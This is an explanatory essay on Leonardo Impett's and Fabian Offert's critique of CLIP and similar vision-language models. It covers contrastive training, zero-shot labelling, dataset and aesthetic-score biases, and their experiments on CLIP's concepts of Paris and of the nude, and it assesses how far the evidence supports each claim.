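# Leonardo Impett's critique of how foundation models see and classify images

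## Who Leonardo Impett is and how CLIP matches images with words

Leonardo Impett is a digital humanities scholar who studies computer vision as part of visual culture, alongside paintings and photographs. His central claim, developed mostly with Fabian Offert of the University of California, Santa Barbara, is that image models such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, reflect a way of seeing specific to a particular culture and time. Anyone who uses such a model to study pictures therefore also learns about the model, and has to examine both.

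In *There Is a Digital Art History*, Impett and Offert (2023) call this an entanglement. They write that studying a corpus (a researcher's chosen collection of images) with CLIP "is always bound up with exploring CLIP's own way of seeing". They conclude that an art historian who uses current machine learning must also, at least in part, do research on machine learning.

Impett studied engineering at Cambridge and then wrote a doctorate on computational methods for the history of art at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, according to the University of Cambridge's profile, *Dr. Leonardo Impett*. His early work used computer vision as a tool. For example, he and the literary scholar Franco Moretti used pose-detection software to study what the art historian Aby Warburg called *Pathosformeln*, the gestures of strong emotion that recur across Western art. He later taught computer science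 at Durham and is now Associate Professor in Digital Humanities in Cambridge's Faculty of English.

By then Impett was also studying the tool itself. From July 2022 to December 2025 he led the Cambridge part of AI Forensics, a project on how to analyse and criticise visual AI systems. The Volkswagen Foundation's record of *AI Forensics* lists a budget of €1,283,800. The project covered datasets, models and their applications, and the Cambridge part dealt mainly with datasets and models. Cambridge Digital Humanities' *Accountability through Interpretability in Visual AI Systems* lists "the implicit philosophy of vision" of current architectures among its topics, meaning what a network's design assumes about sight before it is trained on any pictures.

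Impett has been on leave in Rome since 2025, where he leads a research group at the Bibliotheca Hertziana, the Max Planck Institute for Art History, until 2030. The institute's *Machine Visual Culture* sets out two aims for the group. The first is to study AI systems as cultural objects, with their own assumptions and visual ideologies. The second is to use AI to study the history of art at a scale nobody could manage by eye, which depends on the first aim if the entanglement claim is right.

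### Berger, Marr and "machine seeing"

The phrase "way of seeing" comes from the critic John Berger, whose BBC series and book *Ways of Seeing* (1972) argued that looking at pictures is a political act. Berger's best-known case put European paintings of women beside magazine advertisements, to show how both turn women into objects for a male viewer. In 2016 Impett and three colleagues held a workshop in Cambridge that read Berger together with a very different book, David Marr's *Vision* (1982), a founding text of computational neuroscience. (The most prestigious award in computer vision is the Marr Prize.)

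In *ways of machine seeing*, a post about that workshop, Impett drew one lesson from both books, that vision always implies a point of view. He also worried about systems that score photographs for beauty by how closely they resemble a training set of "good" ones, usually based on the opinions of amateur photographers. If search engines and social networks rank pictures by these scores, people see and share more pictures of that kind, which reinforces the taste of a small group. The post presents this as a possibility and gives no measurements.

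The workshops led to a special issue of the journal *AI & Society*. Its editorial, *Introduction* (Azar, Cox and Impett, 2021), sharpened the contrast between Marr's and Berger's books. Marr treated vision as information processing, in which the visual system starts from a flat sketch of edges, adds surfaces and depth, and ends with a three-dimensional model of the scene. On this account, what someone sees depends on data. For Berger it also depends on what they know and believe, and "the relation between what we see and what we know is never settled". The editors side with Berger. They argue that computer vision inherited from Marr an idea of sight as unmediated, which accounts poorly for ambiguity and not at all for ideology.

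Their editorial divides machine vision into six levels, from social use, through data and algorithms, down to the underlying philosophical axioms. They argued that their fellow critics had done excellent work on datasets and social applications but had "almost nothing to say" about the ideological content of particular algorithms. Much of what Impett has written since, including *Vector Media*, his 2026 book with Offert, addresses that gap.

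The same editorial cautions that "sees" and "learns" are shorthand for calculation when applied to a machine, and this holds for everything that follows. CLIP has a way of seeing only in the sense that its calculations place some pictures and words close together and others far apart, in patterns that a researcher can measure.

### How CLIP learns to match

CLIP is a foundation model, a term Stanford researchers coined in 2021 for a very large model that its makers train once on broad data and others then use for many different tasks. Earlier vision systems mostly did object recognition, assigning images to categories fixed before training, such as those of the photograph collection ImageNet. CLIP has no fixed list of categories and can score how well any picture matches any short text.

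Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describe how OpenAI built CLIP. The team collected 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text, and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each encoder is a neural network that turns its input into a list of numbers, or vector. A final step gives both vectors the same number of entries and scales them to length 1. The resulting vector is the embedding of the image or text. Because both kinds of embedding have the same format, they lie in one shared space, and CLIP compares them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

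At first every direction in this space is arbitrary. Training gives the directions their meaning, through what Radford and colleagues call a contrastive objective. The computer takes a batch of $N$ pairs and scores every image against every caption, which makes $N^2$ scores, of which only $N$ belong to real pairs. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, and $\alpha$ for a scale factor. The quantity that training pushes down is

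$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\alpha s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\alpha s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the share of image $i$'s total score, summed over all the captions in the batch, that goes to its own caption. The second is the share of caption $i$'s total score, summed over all the images, that goes to its own image. The loss $L$ falls towards zero as both shares approach 1, so reducing it favours embeddings that place each image closer to its own caption than to any other. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so a model that scored every pairing equally would have a loss of about 10.4, the natural logarithm of 32,768.

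Two features of this formula matter to Impett's argument. First, it rewards only relative closeness, so a true pair with a similarity of 0.3 does very well if its rivals are at 0.1. Second, it has no term for whether a caption is accurate, fair, or what a careful viewer would write. Training treats whatever text somebody put next to a picture on the web as the right answer, so people's captioning habits directly shape the geometry.

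Radford and colleagues chose the matching task partly because it made training more efficient. They first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a simpler model that ignored word order. Switching the simpler model from word prediction to matching made its training another four times as efficient.

### From similarity to a label

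To classify a picture, a user writes one caption for each possible category. CLIP embeds the picture and the captions, then computes the cosine similarity between the picture and each caption. It multiplies these similarities by the scale factor and passes them through a softmax, a function that turns scores into percentages that add up to 100. The caption with the highest percentage becomes the label. This is usually called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no example pictures.

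Here is an invented example with only two numbers per embedding (real ones have hundreds). A picture has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). The caption "chair" has (0.8, 0.6) and the caption "dog" has (1, 0). Since all the vectors have length 1, the cosine similarity is the sum of the products of their entries:

- chair: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96
- dog: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60

With a scale factor of 10, these become 9.6 and 6.0, and the softmax gives "chair" a probability of $e^{9.6}/(e^{9.6}+e^{6.0})$, or about 97%. Now suppose the picture stays the same but the list of captions changes. "Stool" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), with a similarity of 1.00, and "teapot" has (−0.8, 0.6), with a similarity of 0.

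| Captions on offer | chair | dog | stool | teapot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chair, dog | 97% | 3% | | |
| chair, dog, stool | 40% | 1% | 59% | |
| dog, teapot | | 99.8% | | 0.2% |

The similarity between the picture and "chair" is 0.96 throughout, yet its percentage drops from 97 to 40 when a closer rival appears. In the last row, the same picture is labelled a dog with near certainty because the user offered no better candidate. The percentages compare the candidates only with each other, so whoever writes the candidates has a large influence on the result. The percentages also depend on the scale factor, which training adjusts and which OpenAI capped at 100. At that value, the 97% in the first row would be indistinguishable from 100%.

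Wording also affects the real model's accuracy. Radford and colleagues note that a category name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has one category for construction cranes and another for the birds. Writing "A photo of a" before each name raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 such templates added another 3.5. The best version of CLIP reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, an earlier network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures. CLIP was much weaker at counting objects, classifying satellite images and finding tumours in tissue.

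Search uses the same similarities without the softmax. The user types a phrase, and the computer ranks all the images in a collection by their similarity to it. When Impett and Offert searched the collection of the Museum of Modern Art in New York for "rhythm", they got a mixture that no list of object categories would have produced: sheet music, album covers, audio equipment, regular graphic patterns, and pictures that contained the letters of the word.

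Their bolder example is a search for "Las Meninas", Velázquez's painting of a painter at work, which the museum does not own. The search returned Richard Hamilton's *Picasso's Meninas* and two photographs that play on who is looking at whom. Impett and Offert take this as evidence that CLIP connects works through their composition. They may be right, but Hamilton's print has "Meninas" in its title, and CLIP's training data could have included a captioned reproduction of it, so the search alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

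### Where CLIP-type models are now

A critique of CLIP still concerns a type of model in current use, although OpenAI's original dates from 2021 and is old by the standards of the field. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, call models of this kind "the mainstream approach" to high-level understanding of images. Search engines can compute the embeddings of a collection once, store them, and answer each query by finding the stored embeddings nearest to the query's own. *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026) compares encoders for this kind of search, among them Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder, a CLIP-style model trained on about 2.3 billion image–text pairs. Image generators have also used CLIP's text encoder. The first versions of Stable Diffusion, in 2022, ran the user's prompt through it and used the result to guide the generation of the image.

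SigLIP 2, a later model from Google DeepMind, still has an image encoder and a text encoder, like CLIP, and still learns from pictures and the text around them on the web. Its dataset has 10 billion images with texts in 109 languages, although 90% of the training pairs come from English-language pages. The team also filtered the data to reduce some social biases and added training tasks such as writing captions and filling in hidden parts of an image. On ImageNet, one of the smaller CLIP models scores 68.3%, and a SigLIP 2 model of the same size scores 78.2%.

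SigLIP 2 also uses a different loss, which classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or not, whereas CLIP's loss scores each caption relative to the others in the batch. With SigLIP 2's method, adding "stool" to the list would not change the score for "chair". The arithmetic in the table above is therefore specific to CLIP's softmax, but SigLIP 2 still depends on web captions. A researcher would have to repeat the test on SigLIP 2 to find out whether findings about particular concepts also hold there.

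AIMv2 is less closely related to CLIP. It learns by generating image patches and words of text in sequence, without matching images to text. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares it with contrastive models such as CLIP.

Most people who use these encoders do so through a chat model that accepts pictures. CLIP and its successor SigLIP supplied the visual part of many early ones, according to *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026), and newer families such as Qwen-VL and InternVL keep a separate vision encoder in front of the language model. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, by Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), shows how much these models depend on the encoder. The team joined 70 vision encoders, of CLIP's type and others, to three small language models. They kept the encoders frozen while training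 the rest, so the language model could work only with what its encoder had preserved. They could predict fairly well which combinations would perform best by checking whether pictures that the encoder placed close together had captions that the language model also placed close together (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.90).

Other chat models have moved away from this design. Chameleon and Emu3 convert a picture into discrete codes and process them in the same stream as words, while encoder-free models drop the separate vision encoder. Findings about CLIP don't automatically apply to these models. Checking whether they do is also harder than it was in 2021, when OpenAI put CLIP's weights online for anyone to examine. In *They are locking the black boxes*, Impett (2025) still uses CLIP as the worked example, and argues that scholars need new methods because the systems that followed it are increasingly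 closed.

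## What labels and training images teach a model to see

Object recognition depends on a list of categories that somebody draws up before training. Impett and Offert call such lists rigid and "in themselves meaningless to the computer". They are rigid because a network with ten categories can give only ten answers, so it will put a picture of a teapot under one of them even if none is "teapot". The claim that they are meaningless concerns how a network learns its categories.

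CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs, has ten categories, of which "bird" is number 3. For a picture of a bird, training reduces the loss $-\log p_3$, where $p_3$ is the probability that the network gives to category 3. The formula uses only the category's number, so renaming category 3 "teapot" would not change the training. If $p_3$ is 20%, the loss is about 1.6 whether the other 80% went to "airplane" or to "frog", so the labels carry no information about which mistake is worse. Impett and Offert similarly point out that a network can learn to tell a handwritten 2 from a handwritten 3 without any information that 2 comes first or that either is a number.

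ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words that the psychologist George Miller and colleagues described in 1990. WordNet arranges nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific, in which a marmoset is a kind of monkey and a monkey is a kind of primate. Researchers usually train models on ImageNet without this hierarchy, treating the categories as a flat list. Impett and Offert regard such lists as a leftover from the rule-based AI that was popular until the 1990s, in which programmers wrote down by hand what things exist and how they are related.

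A trained network learns some relations between its categories, but Impett and Offert argue that these come from appearance alone. They cite an algorithm that was especially prone to confuse automobiles with trucks, dogs with cats, deer with horses, and birds with airplanes. People often photograph birds and airplanes against the sky, which would explain the last pair. That pair supports their argument best, because a system with some information about vehicles might also confuse cars with trucks.

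In *Vector Media*, a talk that shares its title with their book, Impett and Offert (2025) described ImageNet's world as "a collection of singular, industrially manufactured consumer goods". "Singular" is fair, since ImageNet's ideal picture is a photograph with one clear object in the middle. "Consumer goods" is an exaggeration, since the version that most networks learned from has about 120 breeds of dog among its 1,000 categories. Still, nearly everything in it is a thing one can point at, and very little is art. Some art historians tried to fix this by training existing networks further on paintings. The gains were often small, and by the time they had adapted one network, someone else had usually published a better one.

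### From labels to captions

CLIP and similar models replace the list of categories with whatever people wrote next to pictures on the web. ImageNet has about 14 million images in roughly 22,000 categories, while LAION-5B has 5.86 billion image–text pairs. LAION, the nonprofit that released it, was founded in 2021 by the German high-school teacher Christoph Schuhmann and also released a collection of 400 million pairs. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026), LAION's researchers built LAION-5B by extracting each image's link and alternative text from Common Crawl, an archive of public websites. Alternative text is the description in a page's code for people who cannot see the picture.

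LAION's collections include drawings, paintings and computer-made images, where ImageNet was meant to hold only photographs. Captions also connect things that a list of objects keeps apart. People write "travel" beside pictures of airplanes and of boats, so training can bring all three together, although no photograph shows travel as an object. (OpenAI never published CLIP's own training pairs, so LAION is a guide to this kind of data and not a record of what CLIP learned from.)

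One advantage of the old list was that critics could read it. In 2019 the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford went through ImageNet's categories for people and found that almost all the images under "terrorist" showed people of Middle Eastern descent. Nobody can read five billion captions that way. Outside researchers found over a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, but only after developers had trained models on it. The training data for many other models is secret. Impett and Offert conclude that critics should spend less time combing through datasets and more time examining the trained model.

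### Van Gogh's chair

The best evidence that the new data matters for art is the failure of an old prediction. In a 2012 interview, the art historian Horst Bredekamp said that machines would never read images. He reported that specialists had recently said that even in a thousand years no computer would recognise van Gogh's painted chair as a chair, because computers have no bodies. About a decade later, Impett and Offert ran van Gogh's *The Bedroom* through Google's commercial image-recognition service, and it found the chair.

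Impett (2024), in *Digital Art History as Critical AI*, grants Bredekamp's point that a painted chair is harder for a computer to recognise than a photographed one. Computer scientists call this the cross-depiction problem. Until the early 2010s they designed their methods for photographs, and these worked poorly on other kinds of picture. In Impett's comparison of two later networks, ResNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2015, loses more than half its accuracy when recognising objects in drawings, while CLIP's accuracy "drops by just 16 percent". He attributes CLIP's smaller drop partly to its training data, which is more varied, less exclusively photographic and 25 times larger.

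The 16 percent is a drop in percentage points. In OpenAI's paper on CLIP, the model scores 76.2% on ImageNet's photographs and 60.2% on sketches of the same categories, so it loses about a fifth of its original accuracy. The ResNet in that comparison also scores 76.2% on the photographs but only 25.2% on the sketches, a loss of two thirds. Impett's "25 times" is an underestimate, because CLIP learned from over 300 times as many pictures as ResNet.

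These figures fit Impett's explanation but do not prove it, because the two models differ in several ways at once. ResNet was trained on the same kind of photograph that the first test uses, so it could have learned patterns that help only on that test. CLIP was not trained specifically for that test, and it learned from sentences, while ResNet learned from category numbers. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

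### Whose pictures?

Impett and Offert changed how they described what large vision models have learned from. In the August 2023 preprint, they wrote that the models had taken in much of "the Western visual canon" as it appears on the internet. In the abstract of the published article, they wrote that the models had taken in a great deal of the internet's visual culture, which leans towards "an exclusionary visual canon".

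The later wording is more careful. It describes the models as trained on the web, and the canon as a slant in the web's contents. It drops "Western" from the sentence, although the published article still lists "cultural Eurocentricity" among the web's biases. Both versions claim that the models "continuously solidify and concretize this canon", because people now use them in all parts of digital life. Neither version counts images by region or period, so evidence for the slant and its reinforcement has to come from elsewhere.

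Impett has since proposed art history itself as a way to find such evidence. His chapter "Digital Art History for Datasets: For an Iconology of AI" appears in *Artificial Intelligence and Art History* (2026), edited by Kathryn Brown. Iconology is the branch of art history that asks what an image meant in the culture that produced it. The chapter's illustrations include the pictures that Microsoft's Bing image generator produced for "lawyers" and "nurses", and an example of *Nachleben* in a neural network. *Nachleben*, or afterlife, was Aby Warburg's word for the return of ancient forms in later art. Impett had earlier used software to measure the gestures that Warburg studied.

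### How a beauty score filters training images

Selecting images for their beauty can slant a dataset. In the talk *The Industrial Automation of Aesthetics in Machine Vision*, Impett (2023) argued that current systems for recognising and generating images rest on specific and arbitrary measurements of beauty. In his account, older systems keep reproducing their standards because developers build those systems into new applications.

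The best-documented case is LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of LAION-5B that Schuhmann selected with an automatic beauty score. Impett is not known to have written about it. Taylor and colleagues audited it and do not cite Impett, so their audit is independent evidence on a claim very close to his.

The scoring program is a small neural network that takes an image's CLIP embedding and returns a number from roughly 1 to 10. It learned from 428,632 images that people had rated.

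| Source of the ratings | Images | Who rated them | Median ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA (2012) | 255,530 | Members of DPChallenge, an English-language photography contest site | 201 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (2022) | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| LAION-Logos (2022) | 26,730 | 18 volunteers | 1 |

LAION described the score as a prediction of how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" But most of the ratings came from members of DPChallenge, who judged how well a photograph did in a contest with a set theme. Pictures in contests on themes such as fear tended to get lower marks. The program also learned only from averages. If half the voters give a photograph 10 and the other half give it 2, its average is 6, the same as for a picture that everyone finds fairly pleasant. AVA's compilers had kept the full spread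 of votes because they thought scores were hard to interpret without their context. In that spread, they found that the photographs people disagreed about were often unconventional.

Taylor and colleagues traced the design decisions through code, documentation and an unlisted YouTube video in which Schuhmann explains them. Schuhmann chose the network's design "just from visual inspection" and the mix of ratings by "subjective taste". He also asked for volunteers to improve on the work, but by January 2026 LAION had not released a replacement.

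Schuhmann then ran the program over the images in LAION-5B with English captions. About 1.2 billion scored at least 4.5, and about 625,000 scored at least 6.5, the level that researchers commonly treat as high quality. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on images selected this way, and the developers of PixArt-Σ, another image generator, used the program on their own data. It is hard to tell whether newer generators still depend on it. In its documentation for Stable Diffusion 3.5, Stability AI mentions only synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data".

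An early version of Stable Diffusion generated the images in the Simulacra set, which made up about a third of what the program learned from. One generator's output therefore helped set the standard developers use to pick pictures for other generators. Impett and Offert describe this kind of loop.

Taylor and colleagues applied the score to 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York to find out which images it rates highly. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, and 173 of those were oil paintings, Japanese woodblock prints, watercolours or photographs. None came from the museum's departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Taylor and colleagues call this an "imperial gaze", a way of judging art by white Western taste.

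Their figures suggest that much of the pattern has to do with the difference between flat pictures and solid objects, a possibility they acknowledge. The median score is 4.71 for the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and 4.72 for European sculpture and decorative arts, where only one of 37,709 images reached 6.5. Greek and Roman art, which is central to the Western canon, has the lowest median in the museum, at 4.29.

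The results of their second test, on 81,444 mostly Western and modern works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, are even harder to explain by a bias towards the canon. Only one of 762 Picassos reached 6.5, and none of 479 works by Dalí did. But 208 of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard reached that score. Both painted French city scenes, and neither would rank above Picasso in any standard history of modern art. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored as high as 6.

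So the score does exclude, as Impett and Offert later put it, but the taste behind it looks more like a photography contest's than a museum's. This fits the source of most of the ratings, as well as Impett's worry in his 2016 post that scoring systems would spread the preferences of a small group of amateur photographers.

Taylor and colleagues also found that captions mentioning women were more common than chance among the top-scoring LAION images, while captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. They connect this with Berger's argument about paintings of women. The evidence for that connection is thin, because readers can't tell from the word "woman" in a caption how the picture shows her. Nude paintings also scored poorly on WikiArt, where 3 of 1,923 reached 6.5, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits.

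It is also unclear where the program's preferences come from. The program receives only CLIP's embedding of each picture, so its scores can reflect only differences that CLIP's embeddings preserve. Some of its preference for realistic landscapes may come from CLIP and some from the raters. Training the same small network on ratings from a different group of people would help separate the two.

### What happens when the data changes

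If the training data causes a bias, changing only the data should change the bias. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google DeepMind with SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP and the predecessor of SigLIP 2. Developers of such models usually keep only the web images that have English captions. Pouget and colleagues trained some models on English pairs alone, some on pairs in all languages, and some on the same worldwide images with every caption machine-translated into English. All the models had the same design and went through 10 billion pairs, and the team trained three of each kind to check that the differences were not due to chance.

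The models then classified pictures without further training. Four of the tests use photographs from many parts of the world, while ImageNet, the usual benchmark, is mostly Western. The figures are the percentages of pictures classified correctly.

| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household items in 63 countries (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
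| Landmarks in 84 countries (GLDv2) | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Objects from six world regions (GeoDE) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages (MaRVL) | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |

Models trained on the translated worldwide data did better than those trained on the English data on all four international tests and worse on ImageNet, and all of these differences are statistically significant. A developer who checked only ImageNet would have concluded that the English data was better. In the landmark results, a model trained only on English data labelled the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto, and São Paulo's cathedral as the Notre-Dame Basilica in Montreal.

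The two worldwide groups learned from the same pictures, yet on all four international tests, translating the captions raised scores more than widening the set of pictures had. The landmark test used English names, so a picture of a Brazilian church with a Portuguese caption may have helped only a little. These results support Impett and Offert's view that words and images shape each other in such a model, and a critique of training images alone would miss much of the effect.

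Training on translated worldwide data narrowed the accuracy gap between the richest and poorest households on Dollar Street by about a sixth. The English-only models classified 29.9% of pictures correctly for households with incomes up to $200 a month and 62.4% for the richest group, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. With the worldwide data, the gap was 27.4 points. The training data may still explain some of the remaining gap, because the worldwide set also comes from the web, where poor households probably post fewer pictures. Some of it may also come from the test, which matches household items to ImageNet's categories.

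The order of training also mattered. Models trained first on worldwide data and then briefly on English data matched or beat the English-only models on the Western benchmarks, and stayed ahead of them on the international ones. Models that started with English data stayed behind on the international tests, even after further training on worldwide data.

*Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) describes a similar experiment with CLIP itself. The researchers translated the captions of 128 million web images into English, filtered the collection again and trained a new model on the result. Filtering again matters because developers often use a model to select which image-caption pairs to keep, and a model that works best in English tends to discard pairs in other languages. The more diverse data also improved results on standard English-language tests, so the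 loss on ImageNet that Pouget and colleagues saw may be avoidable. Developers have been slow to act on such findings, and SigLIP 2 still learned mostly from English-language pages.

Both experiments support the idea that how a model sees depends on whose pictures and captions it learned from. They do not test the claim about the canon, since neither team varied the share of artworks in the data or tested the models on art. Someone could test it by training two models that differ only in how much non-Western art they learn from and comparing them on a museum's collection. Impett and Offert would not expect training data to explain all of the bias, though. They call the route from training data to trained model "always messy and indirect", and attribute part of the bias to the way a model represents images.

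## What tests of CLIP's concepts show about the model and the images

Impett and Offert ran their museum searches for "rhythm" and "Las Meninas" on imgs.ai, an art-history search engine that Offert developed with Peter Bell. For comparison, they put *Las Meninas* itself through Google's image-recognition service, which found the people and the dog and labelled the painter's easel "furniture". Other software might have counted the faces or estimated where each person was looking. The painting is famous for being a picture about making pictures. The viewer sees only the back of the painter's canvas, and a mirror reflects people who stand outside the scene. Object labels don't capture any of this. They also can't capture "rhythm", because sheet music and a regular graphic pattern have no object in common.

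For the published version of their article, Impett and Offert added searches of the Metropolitan Museum's collection for the names of abstract painters. "Rothko" returned Renaissance silks, in which colour and texture are hard to separate. "Mondrian" returned unrelated objects whose photographs all included a colour calibration card, the chart of coloured squares that photographers use to check colours. Impett and Offert take this as a sign that CLIP can match abstraction as well as figures. The "Mondrian" result also shows that CLIP scores the museum's whole photograph, including anything that happens to be in the frame with the object.

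### A map of Paris

In the first of two experiments, Impett and Offert used such scores to study CLIP's concept of Paris. They collected 10,000 Google Street View images of the city, sampled at regular intervals of latitude and longitude. They then computed each image's similarity to the caption "A photo of Paris" and coloured a map of the city by score.

The caption was equally true of every image, but the scores varied widely. They were highest within about 4 km of the Île de la Cité, the island at the city's centre, and much lower further out. The highest-scoring image showed the Arc de Triomphe, and the lowest-scoring one showed the car park of a modern nine-storey housing development.

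Other captions gave different maps. High scores for "Los Angeles" were scattered across the city, with a few hotspots mostly on the edges. A typical image showed an empty road between low industrial buildings. The image with the highest score for "New York" showed a bus in front of a large brutalist office block. That spot also had one of the highest scores for "dystopian", but the top score went to the inside of a laser tag venue on the outskirts.

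Impett and Offert conclude that CLIP represents Paris as a city of landmarks and Haussmann's boulevards, an image tied to tourism, national identity and state power. They called this CLIP's "mental image" of Paris in their preprint, but used a less psychological term, "vector imaginary", in the published article.

The Los Angeles map is a useful control. If central streets simply looked more like photographs of a city, they should have scored higher for any city's name, and they did not. The link to tourism is plausible because people have more reason to write "Paris" under a picture of a monument than under one of a car park. But Impett and Offert did not check the captions or ask people to rate the same images. A Parisian might well agree that the Arc de Triomphe looks more like Paris than a car park does. CLIP would then have picked up a common stereotype, which still fits the claim that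 its concepts come from a particular culture.

The "New York" and "dystopian" results are weaker evidence, because one of the 10,000 images has to rank first for any caption, even if its similarity to that caption is low.

### Naked and nude

In the second experiment, Impett and Offert used their browser tool, 2D CLIP, which plots pictures by their similarity to two words, one on each axis. They plotted 1,000 images from the Art Institute of Chicago against the words "naked" and "nude".

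Most European languages do not distinguish between "naked" and "nude", but critics writing in English have argued about the distinction for decades. In *The Nude* (1956), the art historian Kenneth Clark associated nakedness with embarrassment and the nude with a "balanced, prosperous, and confident body". John Berger replied that a body "has to be seen as an object in order to become a nude". The art historian Lynda Nead rejects the distinction because, in her view, nobody ever sees a body free of representation.

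On the chart, the pictures lie close to a diagonal line. Those that score higher for "naked" also score higher for "nude", so the small departures from the line are the interesting part. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that "nude" scores tend to be 0.01 higher than "naked" scores across the collection. A picture is then unusually "nude" if its "nude" score exceeds its "naked" score by more than 0.01, and unusually "naked" if the difference is smaller.

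| Invented picture | "naked" | "nude" | Distance from the collection's trend | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reclining figure | 0.240 | 0.270 | +0.020 | +0.030 |
| Standing figure | 0.280 | 0.270 | −0.020 | −0.010 |
| Seated figure | 0.250 | 0.255 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| Landscape | 0.120 | 0.130 | 0 | +0.010 |

The reclining and standing figures have the same score for "nude" but fall on opposite sides of the trend. The seated figure is slightly "naked" or slightly "nude" depending on whether it is measured against the trend or by the plain difference between its two scores. By plain difference even the landscape is more nude than naked, so the trend is the better measure. But the trend depends on which other pictures are in the collection, and adding a few hundred photographs could move the seated figure to the other side. Impett and Offert refer only to an "imaginary diagonal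 line", so the pictures furthest from it are the best evidence.

Jules Joseph Lefebvre's *Odalisque* (1874), which shows a woman lying on red cushions with her back to the viewer, is at the "nude" extreme. Many other reclining and seated women are on the same side. The scenes there are generally still, but they include Tintoretto's *Tarquin and Lucretia*, a scene of sexual violence. Ferdinand Hodler's *Day (Truth)*, which shows a woman standing and facing the viewer with her arms outstretched, is at the "naked" extreme. Hodler's confident figure should be the nude under Clark's definition. Berger's definition fits this pair better, since Lefebvre's painting presents the woman much more as something to look at.

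CLIP could also have learned to connect the word with the pose from titles alone, since "Reclining Nude" is a standard title for a painting. That connection would still reflect a cultural habit, but it would be weaker evidence of how CLIP represents women.

The sculptures are harder to reconcile with Clark. CLIP placed the mostly male classical figures on the "naked" side, including a Hercules after Lysippos, the Greek sculptor whom Clark credited with "some of the finest nudes in art". In their preprint, Impett and Offert wrote that CLIP's concept of the nude was gendered and depended on medium. In the published article, they said only that it "seems strongly gendered" and asked whether medium might matter too.

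This sample cannot show whether a low "nude" score is due to the subject being male or the work being a sculpture, because the unclothed men are either in sculptures or beside unclothed women. One female sculpture, a copy of Praxiteles' Aphrodite of Knidos, also scored higher for "naked" than for "nude". That suggests the medium matters, but it is a single work without a head or limbs. A collection with many painted men and sculpted women would be a much better test.

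Alfred Stieglitz's photograph of Georgia O'Keeffe's bare torso scored highest for both words. Impett and Offert suggest that photography is CLIP's privileged medium, which would fit its training data's bias towards photographs. But the torso also fills the frame, and *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which CLIP's image encoder favoured large objects. One photograph is not enough to tell whether the medium or the torso's size explains the scores.

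### Why CLIP is not a neutral instrument

Impett and Offert relate both experiments to their entanglement claim. Each score depends on the picture, the phrase and everything the model learned in training, but it is a single number, so the researcher cannot tell from it how much each contributed.

A historian might find that CLIP scores a museum's paintings higher for "nude" as the nineteenth century goes on. Painters may have changed how they showed bodies, or later paintings may just look more like the pictures that people now caption "nude" online. The historian could ignore the second possibility if CLIP were a neutral instrument. One can check a thermometer against an agreed standard, but this score has none, because Clark, Berger and Nead disagree about what a nude is.

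The claim that every result depends on both the model and the corpus is true of CLIP and, in some form, of any measuring instrument. In the published article, Impett and Offert make the much stronger claim that researchers "can never quite isolate" the network from what they study. The experiments do not establish this, because Impett and Offert did not try to separate the two. They used one model and a few prompts of their own choosing, and they call the experiments "mere suggestions for potential directions".

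Researchers could try to separate what CLIP's scores show about the model from what they show about the pictures by scoring the same pictures with several models, rewording the prompts, or comparing the scores with people's judgments. A result that appears with only one model is probably about that model. Agreement is harder to interpret, because several models trained on web captions could all have the same bias, and people's judgments also reflect their own culture. These comparisons are therefore better at finding a model's quirks than at isolating what belongs to the pictures alone.

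### Comparing models, prompts and people

Asperti and colleagues tested nine OpenAI versions of CLIP on 1,521 paintings and drawings from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. They used each version to match every work with a summary of its description. The correct summary ranked first for 66% to 83% of the works, depending on the version.

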